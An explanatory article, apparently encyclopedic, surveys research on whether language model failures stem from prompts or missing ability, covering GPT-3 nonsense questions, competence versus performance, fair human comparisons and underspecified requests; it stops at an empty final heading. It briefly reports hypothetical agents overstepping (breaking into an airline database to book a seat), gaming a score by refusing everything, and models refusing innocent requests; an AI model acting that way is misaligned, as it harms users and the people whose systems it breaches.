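# Do language models fall short of people only because of how they are asked? Prompting, "try harder" and reliability

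## The claim that models only need better instructions

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It relies on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is everything it reads before it answers and may include instructions, a question, examples and background. Changing the prompt can turn a wrong answer into a right one. So when a model fails at something people find easy, its defenders often blame the prompt, and they add that people also need instructions, time and a second try. Critics answer that a person would not have needed the help. The dispute goes back at least to the summer of 2020, when OpenAI let outside testers use its language model GPT-3.

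### The nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) tested how easily a questioner could tell GPT-3 from a person. He opened each session with OpenAI's default prompt, five plain factual questions with correct answers, then asked his own questions. GPT-3 correctly said how many legs a frog has and how many eyes a giraffe has. It also said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said it did. He advised Turing test judges to ask some nonsense questions, but noted that his prompt contained none and that other prompts could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

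Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, argued on Twitter that GPT-3 continues a text, and that Lacker's text didn't specify what the AI in the conversation could and could not do. Cammarata added an instruction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense getting that reply. With these additions, GPT-3 began to object to nonsense questions.

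Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, wondered whether Cammarata had got lucky, and tried an expanded version of the prompt on sensible questions as well. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it could not have answered, such as the password to Larry Page's email. At first it also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. It accepted the question once the prompt included two sensible "How" examples, and Sabeti counted this as a success. He then rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions on the same subjects, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

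With the new prompt, GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones. These rates would have been similar if the instruction had merely made it more dismissive, so the prompt did bring out some real ability to tell the two apart. The Hawaii questions suggest that GPT-3 did this partly by reacting to vocabulary.

The dispute reopened in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had given 13 October 2017 as the date of Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge. His article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, called the model "cluelessly clueless". The LessWrong user rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) with a short instruction, similar to Cammarata's, that often let GPT-3 tell sense from nonsense.

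Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would reply "yo be real" to meaningful questions that people rarely ask. It sometimes did, as when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis had altered the prompt for this test by adding three examples and allowing "I don't know" as a third answer, which GPT-3 gave when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When he reran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to the ones that had received that reply before. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance at sorting the questions but "certainly not reliable", and admitted that his sample was very small.

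Defenders also pointed to sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws from these, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. For the question about bonks, under Cammarata's prompt, Sabeti found a probability of 36% for the "yo" of "yo be real" and 17.5% for the "A" that opens "A quoit has two bonks." One LessWrong commenter posted a list on which GPT-3 had dismissed several sensible questions. Another reran the list on settings that generate twenty answers and keep the most probable. GPT-3 now mostly replied, reasonably, that no record existed, but it also dismissed as nonsense a question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla, which it had got right the first time.

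Another commenter on the same post argued that the instruction itself made the task too easy. Nonsense questions are rare, so a listener needs strong evidence before objecting to one, and the instruction supplies much of that evidence in advance. The commenter guessed that the chance of a question being nonsense is 1 in 10,000 before anyone mentions nonsense and about 1 in 3 afterwards, and assumed that a listener needs to be 80% sure before objecting. An unwarned listener therefore starts at odds of 1:9,999 and has to reach 4:1, which takes evidence favouring nonsense by a factor of about 40,000. A warned listener starts at 1:2 and needs a factor of 8, which a crude cue, such as two words from unrelated fields, might supply. If this is right, Cammarata's prompt not only cleared up a misunderstanding but also changed the task from noticing that something is wrong to sorting questions into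 two piles.

The trade-off that Sabeti and Davis ran into persists in newer models. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared plain asking with methods that make a model look for false assumptions in a question. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false assumptions also "corrected" more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer one at a time, it rejected at least 93% of the false ones and accepted at most a third of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in only about 13 of 100 real user questions. When they weighted each method's score to match, with 13% for flawed questions and 87% for sound ones, plain asking did best.

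Some models, though, now object to meaningless questions without being told to. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, published by Arena, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. The share of clear objections ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges. All the models got the same questions, so better prompting cannot explain the spread, which Arena attributes to training.

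### The comparison with people

Experiences like Cammarata's suggested a general rule, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern tweeted on 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A right answer, unless it was a lucky guess, shows that the model can produce it, while a wrong answer shows only that this prompt, with these settings, failed to elicit it. This reasoning is sound, but it suits the models' defenders because nobody can try every prompt. Critics may fairly ask whether any result could refute the defenders' claim.

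*Techniques to improve reliability* (OpenAI, 2022) makes the same point by comparison with human arithmetic. Few people can multiply 13 by 17 instantly, but that doesn't mean they can't multiply. With pen and paper, they can work out 130 + 70 + 21 = 221. GPT-3 likewise had to answer immediately unless the prompt gave it room to work through the problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. The same words did not help with simple maths problems or common-sense questions, which people find easy.

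Developers have since built reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer and often have an adjustable effort setting. In its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic describes thinking as always on in its newest Claude models, but most of them still answer directly when a query seems easy. So a model's mistakes can now be blamed on a lack of time to think mainly when a question looks easier than it is.

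The guide also compares the model to a brilliant new employee who lacks context. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in June, made a similar comparison. He argued that claiming it takes no skill to use models is like claiming that managers have nothing to learn because employees do whatever you tell them.

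In 2025 Scott Alexander reversed the argument in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten. God promotes humans as an impressive new kind of intelligence, and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, is the sceptic. Iblis grants that humans can answer maths problems correctly in controlled situations but denies that they understand maths. One man he interviewed could solve the problems he had met at school but not a new one that called for the same function. God replies that the fault is in the architecture, since humans can hold only about seven chunks of information without a scratchpad, and that Iblis should have let the man use Thinking Mode. Iblis then brings up people who cannot see that two things that each weigh a pound weigh the same, and a PhD who cannot draw Europe from memory. God blames ambiguous phrasing in one case and an obsolete version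 in another. When God credits deliberative reasoning with curing a moral failing, Iblis complains that humans now refuse completely innocent requests, which is close to what Davis had found with GPT-3.

The serious point of Alexander's satirical dialogue is that anyone who treats one silly answer as proof that a model understands nothing must either think the same of people who give silly answers or name a difference between the two. But the dialogue contains no error counts, so we can't use it to judge whether people make such mistakes as often as models do on the same questions, or whether the same remedies work on both.

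### Three versions of the claim

"It only needs better instructions" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The modest version of the claim, that some failures disappear with better instructions, is true, and few critics need to deny it. One real example is enough to prove it, and the jump from 18% to 79% on word problems is hard to explain otherwise. To refute it, a critic would have to show that in every apparent example the prompt either gave the answer away or pushed the model towards one kind of reply whether or not it fitted. Sabeti's counts are evidence against the second possibility for his own prompt.

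A stronger version of the claim holds that most failures disappear with better prompting. Gwern reported in 2020 that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a March 2026 interview, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch and the Loopy Era of AI*, that when AI agents don't work, it feels to a large extent like a "skill issue" on the user's side rather than a missing capability. Both men are unusually good at prompting and were describing problems they had chosen to work on.

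Testing whether better instructions would fix "most" failures requires a defined set of failures to count. A fair test would collect failures before anyone tried to repair them and give competent prompters a fixed number of attempts. Each repair would then be tried on fresh questions, including some that the model used to get right. If fewer than half of the repairs passed, the claim would be false for that kind of task. It might well be true for word problems but false for questions with faulty premises, where Wang and colleagues found it hard to improve on plain asking.

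The strongest version of the claim is that people and models differ only in how much instruction they need. It would be refuted by a single task that people can do from the bare question and that a model still fails after full instructions, short of being told the answer. It would also count against the claim if a model with complete instructions got the same question right on one run and wrong on the next far more often than people do, since the model would then be lacking something other than instruction. The spread in BullshitBench scores does not count against this version, because a defender can say that the models at 2% simply need more instruction. It would count against it if those models still failed after getting that instruction, or began rejecting good questions along with the bad.

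### What a wrong answer can mean

These versions are hard to test because a wrong answer may mean that the request left something out, that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and did not use it. On Cammarata's reading, Lacker's prompt left something out, because it gave no sign that objecting was allowed. GPT-3's statement that the number before a million is "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine" looks more like a missing ability, though one prompt cannot establish that. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) describes a possible case of an unused ability, in which models answer a maths or coding question even though, before they write anything, they carry an internal signal marking it as impossible.

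In this debate, capability means what a model can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it. Reliability means how often it does what it is capable of on an ordinary run with an ordinary request. A model can be very capable but unreliable, and a user who asks a question once mostly experiences its reliability.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, repeated runs, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score on a plain request and its score after elicitation. This gap can still be large. Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI 3 in the default set-up and 99.9% in OpenAI's own set-up, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests. On that description, the improvement came from memory, not wording, so a large elicitation gap doesn't necessarily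 mean that anyone gave poor instructions.

Ziyang Wang (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Benchmark* that high scores on the hardest tests give limited insight into how reliable models are in routine, simple situations, where weaknesses persist. Models of late 2026 prove major theorems, so if one of them gives the wrong answer about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the cause must be something more specific than general weakness.

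## Giving people and models the same test

A critic who says that no person would make a model's mistake may be comparing one answer from the model with people at their best. Psychologists who compare infants with adults, or chimpanzees with children, have long had to guard against this. They rely mainly on a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in the 1960s between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

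Both examples come from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. He argued that before people conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks knowledge, they should check whether the test kept it from showing what it knows. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When they watch a puppet show, they look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that things fall.

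This reasoning could excuse any failure, so Firestone also describes a failure it doesn't excuse. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

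Firestone describes three ways to make a test fair. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as a filter that imitates the retina, or give people a machine's limitation. They can also choose different materials for each, as psychologists do when they reward rodents with water and adults with money. Limiting people explained a well-known odd result, that image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

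One difference remained after this scrutiny. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when the task was to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and giving the networks human limitations would hardly have helped them. Firestone concluded that the difference was real, at least for networks of that design.

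### Lampinen's nested sentences

Firestone wrote mainly about image classifiers. Lampinen (2024) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*. One example from the study begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters". The next word should be "interrupts", not "interrupt", because its subject is "boy", but the nouns before and after "boy" are plural. This pattern of plural, singular, plural is the hardest of the eight in the study.

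Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than language models did. But the people had first completed 40 practice trials, which covered all the sentence types with different vocabulary, and they got feedback after every answer in both the practice and the test. The models got only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that each procedure was normal in its own field, since psychologists train their subjects and language-model researchers often test without examples.

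To narrow the difference, Lampinen put a few correct sentences in front of each question. The shorter prompt had two: "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." The longer prompt had eight, of which only one or two were as long as the test sentences. None had the hardest pattern or shared nouns or verbs with the test. Lampinen counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

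On the hardest pattern, DeepMind's Chinchilla model was wrong 91.8% of the time without a prompt, 19.2% with a two-sentence prompt and 15.8% with an eight-sentence prompt. With the two-sentence prompt, it made fewer errors than the trained people on every pattern. A model a tenth of its size also beat them. Lampinen then nested the sentences one level deeper, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy…". Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest of these rose to 38.7%, still lower than people's error rate on the easier version.

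Using human data that Lakretz shared, Lampinen looked at how people did the first time they saw each kind of error after their training. They were wrong 53.7% of the time on the hardest pattern and 61.8% of the time on another (plural, singular, singular). Neither rate is clearly different from guessing. People may have improved as the test went on, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and only 55 people finished the test, each seeing the hardest pattern five times.

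The two tests still differed. The people read Italian, while the models read English. People had to notice a grammatical error and could wait until the end of the sentence, whereas Chinchilla only had to favour one of two verbs. So the study is good evidence that the original gap came from the test conditions, but weaker evidence that Chinchilla was better at grammar than people.

### When the instructions make no sense

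Critics can also be wrong about how people treat instructions. In 2022 Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick gave models a standard task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and varied the instruction. The models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. This suggested that they weren't reading instructions as people do, but nobody had checked how people respond to such instructions.

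*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) ran the experiment on people. It collected 597 responses through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and kept 504, dropping those from people who had rushed. Each person's first question was the test, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier items, and the four questions that followed were controls. The experiment used 22 instructions and 194 different items. Four models were given the same items: T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

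Irrelevant instructions had similar effects on people and models. In one item, a complaint about inflections replaced the instruction between the two sentences. People still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and 79% of their answers were right. The models scored between 67% and 83%. Apparently people also default to this task when nobody tells them what to do, so the habit is not peculiar to models.

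For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the stated task had the opposite answer to the usual task, which was to judge whether one passage followed from another. One instruction asked whether two passages had the same meaning. People answered that question, and so scored zero on the usual task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the usual task, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Over all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, though its results varied a lot.

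This second result counts against the view that models only need better instructions. The instructions were misleading only about what the researchers were measuring, and they were clear about what to do. People followed them, but the older models often did something else. GPT-4's results suggest that the problem was already shrinking in 2023.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The form of the answer also matters in a test. A researcher who can read the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can test its grammar without asking it anything. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If the researcher instead quotes the phrase and asks which word should come next, the model has to have learned the pattern and also be able to answer a question about it.

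Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model questions with reading the probabilities it assigns to words, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judging a sentence on its own, and choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. When asked, the models did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one alone. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

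Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar does not show that it lacks the grammar. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its replies as its performance. They gave the models no examples, though, and left out chat models such as ChatGPT because OpenAI did not reveal their probabilities.

Their finding also complicates Lampinen's comparison. He read Chinchilla's probabilities, while the people had to report errors, so the model may have had the easier form of test. Chatbot users see only the model's replies, so they may get a wrong answer even when its probabilities favor the right one.

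### Reading failure as incompetence

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily ask whether a model's good score might hide a lack of competence, but seldom ask whether a bad score might hide competence. The paper lists three kinds of obstacle that can produce a bad score.

The test may demand some extra skill, such as reporting on grammar rather than just using it. One disputed case involves analogy puzzles made from strings of letters. Models had matched or surpassed average human scores on these puzzles, but did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. They inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have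 to track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

A model may also have too little computation to work with. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat its internal processing before it writes a word. Huginn was given a sentence about needing larger jars and asked whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. With the same prompt each time, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

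One process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers found that while a small network was developing a general method for a kind of addition, answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results. Its scores recovered when further training removed the memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's ability because it works differently from the human one. In their view, a model with a general method for adding can add, even if no person does it that way, but a model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it would fail on new ones.

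The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy discuss, denies that language models have any hidden competence of this sort. He argued in 2023 that people can recover from a slip if they get more time, but that more time doesn't help a language model, so when it fails, its competence is at fault. That reasonably described a model that had to answer at once, but it doesn't fit Huginn, or today's reasoning models, which can get a question wrong with a short line of thought and right with a longer one.

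It is harder to decide which demands are extra. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Counting seems separate from analogy, but a critic could answer that keeping track of positions is part of solving this kind of analogy. The dispute becomes testable if the model's defender says in advance what would remove the obstacle. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can run code should do about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the normal one. If it still does worse with the shuffled one, the counting explanation has failed, as the vocal tract explanation did for Nim.

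Even when a model fails only because of how it was asked, people sometimes conclude too much from this. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. That is close to capability, so showing that a model is competent doesn't show that it is reliable.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents the distinction between competence and performance as protection against both seeing human abilities in a model too easily and missing abilities that don't look human. It also reports that some models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could give the definition would. This failure is hard to blame on the test, because a model that can define the term has presumably understood what the request means.

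### Examples, practice and a lifetime of experience

One objection to Lampinen's remedy is that the prompt may have taught Chinchilla the answer, rather than putting it on an equal footing with people who had practised.

Lampinen's own checks make this unlikely. In one, the prompt was eight sentences with no nesting, such as "The dogs eat meat by the bushes." Chinchilla still made far fewer errors than people on the hardest pattern, although the prompt contained nothing it could have copied. He also searched the web text in the training data and found none of the test sentences. A looser search for the same structure gave 181 matches. He read 50 of them, and all began with a singular noun, unlike the hardest sentences in the test. So Chinchilla probably learned to handle nesting from related sentences in training, and the prompt mostly showed that the task called for careful, grammatical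 writing.

Simply telling Chinchilla what was wanted worked less well. An instruction to complete the sentences carefully and with correct grammar made little difference. A prompt that introduced the sentences as Noam Chomsky's examples of challenging but grammatical English reduced errors substantially, but Chinchilla still performed below chance on the hardest pattern.

Examples can teach a task to people as well as to models. In a small pilot study by Webson and colleagues, undergraduates answered 32 questions under one instruction. One student was told to judge whether a sentence paraphrased a passage, but got feedback based on whether the sentence followed from the passage. The student soon worked this out and began answering the second question instead.

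The content of the examples therefore matters. Lampinen left the hardest pattern out of his prompts and roughly balanced singular and plural, so that repeating one answer would not work. Errors rose when he shuffled sentences between prompts and lost that balance. Cammarata's prompt for GPT-3 revealed more, since its examples included the reply that nonsense should get, which is closer to practising on the test itself. Lakretz's human subjects also had some of this advantage, since they practised on sentences with the hardest pattern, though never with the error they would later have to find.

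Giving models examples does not always close the gap with people. Lampinen cites work by Kanishka Misra and colleagues on whether models can tell which properties a thing inherits from its category. A few examples helped, but how much they helped depended on the model and on whether a misleading shortcut was available. The models remained less robust than people.

The lifetime of background that a person brings to the test is more like a model's training than its prompt, although defenders sometimes call it a very long prompt. Background and training both come before the test, and neither is about the particular question. If the person's experience counts as help, so does the model's training, which includes far more text than anyone could read. Lampinen himself leaves open whether a model could learn nested sentences from a human amount of language. Researchers also can't take the background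 away from people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a driver watching for pedestrians cannot separate what they know about pedestrians from everything else they know.

One part of a person's background does work like a prompt. People in an experiment know they are in one and that the experimenter wants correct answers. Lampinen thinks this is why language models need different treatment from the cognitive models that psychologists build to explain a single ability. A cognitive model might learn only from correct sentences in a simple grammar, and it then needs no introduction to the test because it has never done anything else. Language models belong to a broader class called foundation models, which learn from very varied material. Chinchilla's included hurried forum comments and jokes about bad translations, where a wrong verb can be a plausible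 continuation. Lampinen compares testing a foundation model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

He expresses the idea as a sum over the contexts the model might be in, each weighted by how well it fits the prompt, plus terms for bias and noise. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the right verb a probability of 90% in careful prose and 20% in a careless forum post. If nothing in the prompt favours careful prose, and the model gives it a weight of only 30%, the right verb gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%, and the model picks the wrong one. If two well-formed sentences in the prompt raise that weight to 90%, the right verb gets 83%, even though the model's grammar is the same.

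This is a good defence of Chinchilla, which was trained only to continue text. It is weaker for today's assistants, which developers have trained to treat a prompt as a request and answer it. Webson and colleagues chose models trained this way partly for that reason.

Lampinen makes a demand of the critics too: "We should evaluate humans." Without data on how people perform, a critic can easily hold a model to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning that the critic scores the machine against an inflated idea of human competence.

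### A checklist for a fair comparison

Several groups have published advice on comparing people with machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that some of it is adapted from research on animals and children. Seven conditions matter most for claims about prompting.

- Instructions. People and models should get the same explanation of the task. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) did this with 50 people, who read instructions matching the models' prompts. Even so, the people played a graphical version of the game and the models a text version.

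- Practice. If people get practice trials, the model should get examples, and neither should practise on the very thing under test. Practice can change human scores noticeably. When people repeated a word-sorting task in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%, so a model that scored 95% would have beaten them at the start and lost at the end.

- Time. A model that must answer at once is comparable to a person who must do the same. With extended reasoning, the models in the game study matched or exceeded people at drawing inferences, but not at sampling, the part of the game that involves gathering evidence. A report that gives only one effort setting can mislead in either direction.

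- Answer format. Both should choose from the same options, or both should answer freely. Where the measures differ in kind, only the pattern of results is comparable. *Automatic or Controlled?* sets people's reaction times beside models' probabilities and compares only whether they move in the same direction.

- Incentive. Webson and colleagues paid people ten cents for each correct answer. Nobody can pay a model, but a researcher can put the same offer in the prompt and see whether it matters. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests models with and without a promise of money, and also with a neutral prompt that mentions neither pay nor human behaviour.

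- Number of attempts. One answer from a person should stand against one run of the model, not the best of twenty. Repeated attempts are hard to match, because people get tired and remember what they said before, while each fresh run of a model starts without either problem.

- The human subjects. Experts, students and paid crowdworkers will give different baselines, and so will different rules for leaving people out. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) recorded 58 people and excluded the 17 who scored below 80%, so its human group contains nobody who did badly. Webson and colleagues found that when they put the people who had rushed back in, scores under every kind of instruction drifted towards 50%. There are good reasons to exclude people who aren't paying attention, but a model compared with those who remain is up against attentive people,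 not average ones.

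## Checking what the request left out

Giving people and a model the same instructions makes a comparison fairer, but those instructions can still be incomplete. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't say that it should come in a cup, that it should arrive today, or that the friend shouldn't take it from a stranger. The friend knows this from habit and the situation, and asks if something important is still unclear. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent responses would all be valid.

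The coffee example comes from Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). They argue that more careful requests can't solve the problem, because nobody can list every exception. They take an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

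Schneier, a security expert, and Raghavan want to measure how far a system departs from what a reasonable person would take a request to mean. An agent might misread a request and buy a coffee plantation, or understand a request perfectly and break into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. They exclude plain errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's. The tests would offer tempting misreadings and shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, or put the same request in several contexts that each call for a different action. Scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour and the harm it would do. They must also reflect whether the agent did the job, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything or endlessly asking questions.

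Schneier and Raghavan offer no scores yet and expect the first versions to be crude. But their standard already helps to decide whether a failure is due to the model or the request. If a reasonable person would have understood the request, a longer prompt that fixes the failure makes up for a weakness in the model. The request lacked something if that person would have had to guess or ask. Some cases will be disputed, since people of different ages and backgrounds also misunderstand each other.

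### How models fill the gaps

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models, with prompts that stated only some of the requirements. Leaving a requirement out lowered the models' accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did well on unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and poorly on those that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

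These guesses were unstable. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. But stating every requirement also caused failures. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but performance also fell on many that didn't. So a defender who keeps adding sentences to a prompt may fix one failure and cause another.

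In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. The requests left some requirements unstated, but the model could discover them by exploring the phone. For instance, a request to delete old documents implicitly excludes files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Ordinary requests probably go wrong less often, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models also couldn't ask the user anything. Still, in 156 partial failures where the model could have found what it needed, a common fault was acting without checking the calendar or the existing settings. A longer request might have prevented such failures, but checking the phone would have prevented them too.

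Running a request several times can fail to reveal what it left out, because models often answer a vague request the same way each time. Richter and Papadakis (2026) showed this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. When asked to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the task's hidden tests required the largest whole number. Models settled on a single wrong reading like this in more than 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a standard set of beginners' programming problems, and in over 50% on some deliberately vaguer versions. Many programmers would surely have read the task as Claude did, so its guess was reasonable, but the request looked clear only because the answers were consistent.

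### Whether models ask

A person who can't guess what a question means can ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, many of them ambiguous in the way that "Who played Annie?" is, since there are several films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, but many also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, the models nearly always did. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, requested clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

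More recent models have similar trouble. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 coding and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. Many of these became apparent only after the model had started work. The model had a tool that would answer any question about a real gap. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 86.0%. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 39.3% and 17.3%. The drop is so steep partly because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that a model could almost never resolve by guessing, and a model that overlooked even one gap failed the task.

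Training can reduce this weakness. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Agents can also ask too many questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that compares several draft programs and asks about the differences produces many unnecessary ones.

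To find out how much of a failure is due to the request, a researcher can compare a vague request with a complete one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, did this with 100 software tasks based on real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Another AI model played the client. Two of the smaller models attempted every task under three conditions, with these success rates:

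| Model | Vague request only | After questioning the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Most of the failures on the vague request were therefore not failures of programming ability. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 49% to 75% when it had every requirement. But the client would have explained the missing requirements if asked, or had explained them and the model didn't use the answers well. Even with every requirement, the model still failed a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models in the study, delivered 67% of the projects after questioning the client. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) likewise found that getting answers is only part of the difficulty, because agents must also organise scattered answers and turn them into decisions about the code.

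People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually went ahead, sometimes creating extra work for themselves, whereas language models sometimes asked. In *FinInteract* (2026), people who could ask about ambiguous financial questions resolved only 30% of a sample of 50. The models resolved fewer, although some were more likely than the people to ask about the right kind of ambiguity.

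### The new employee

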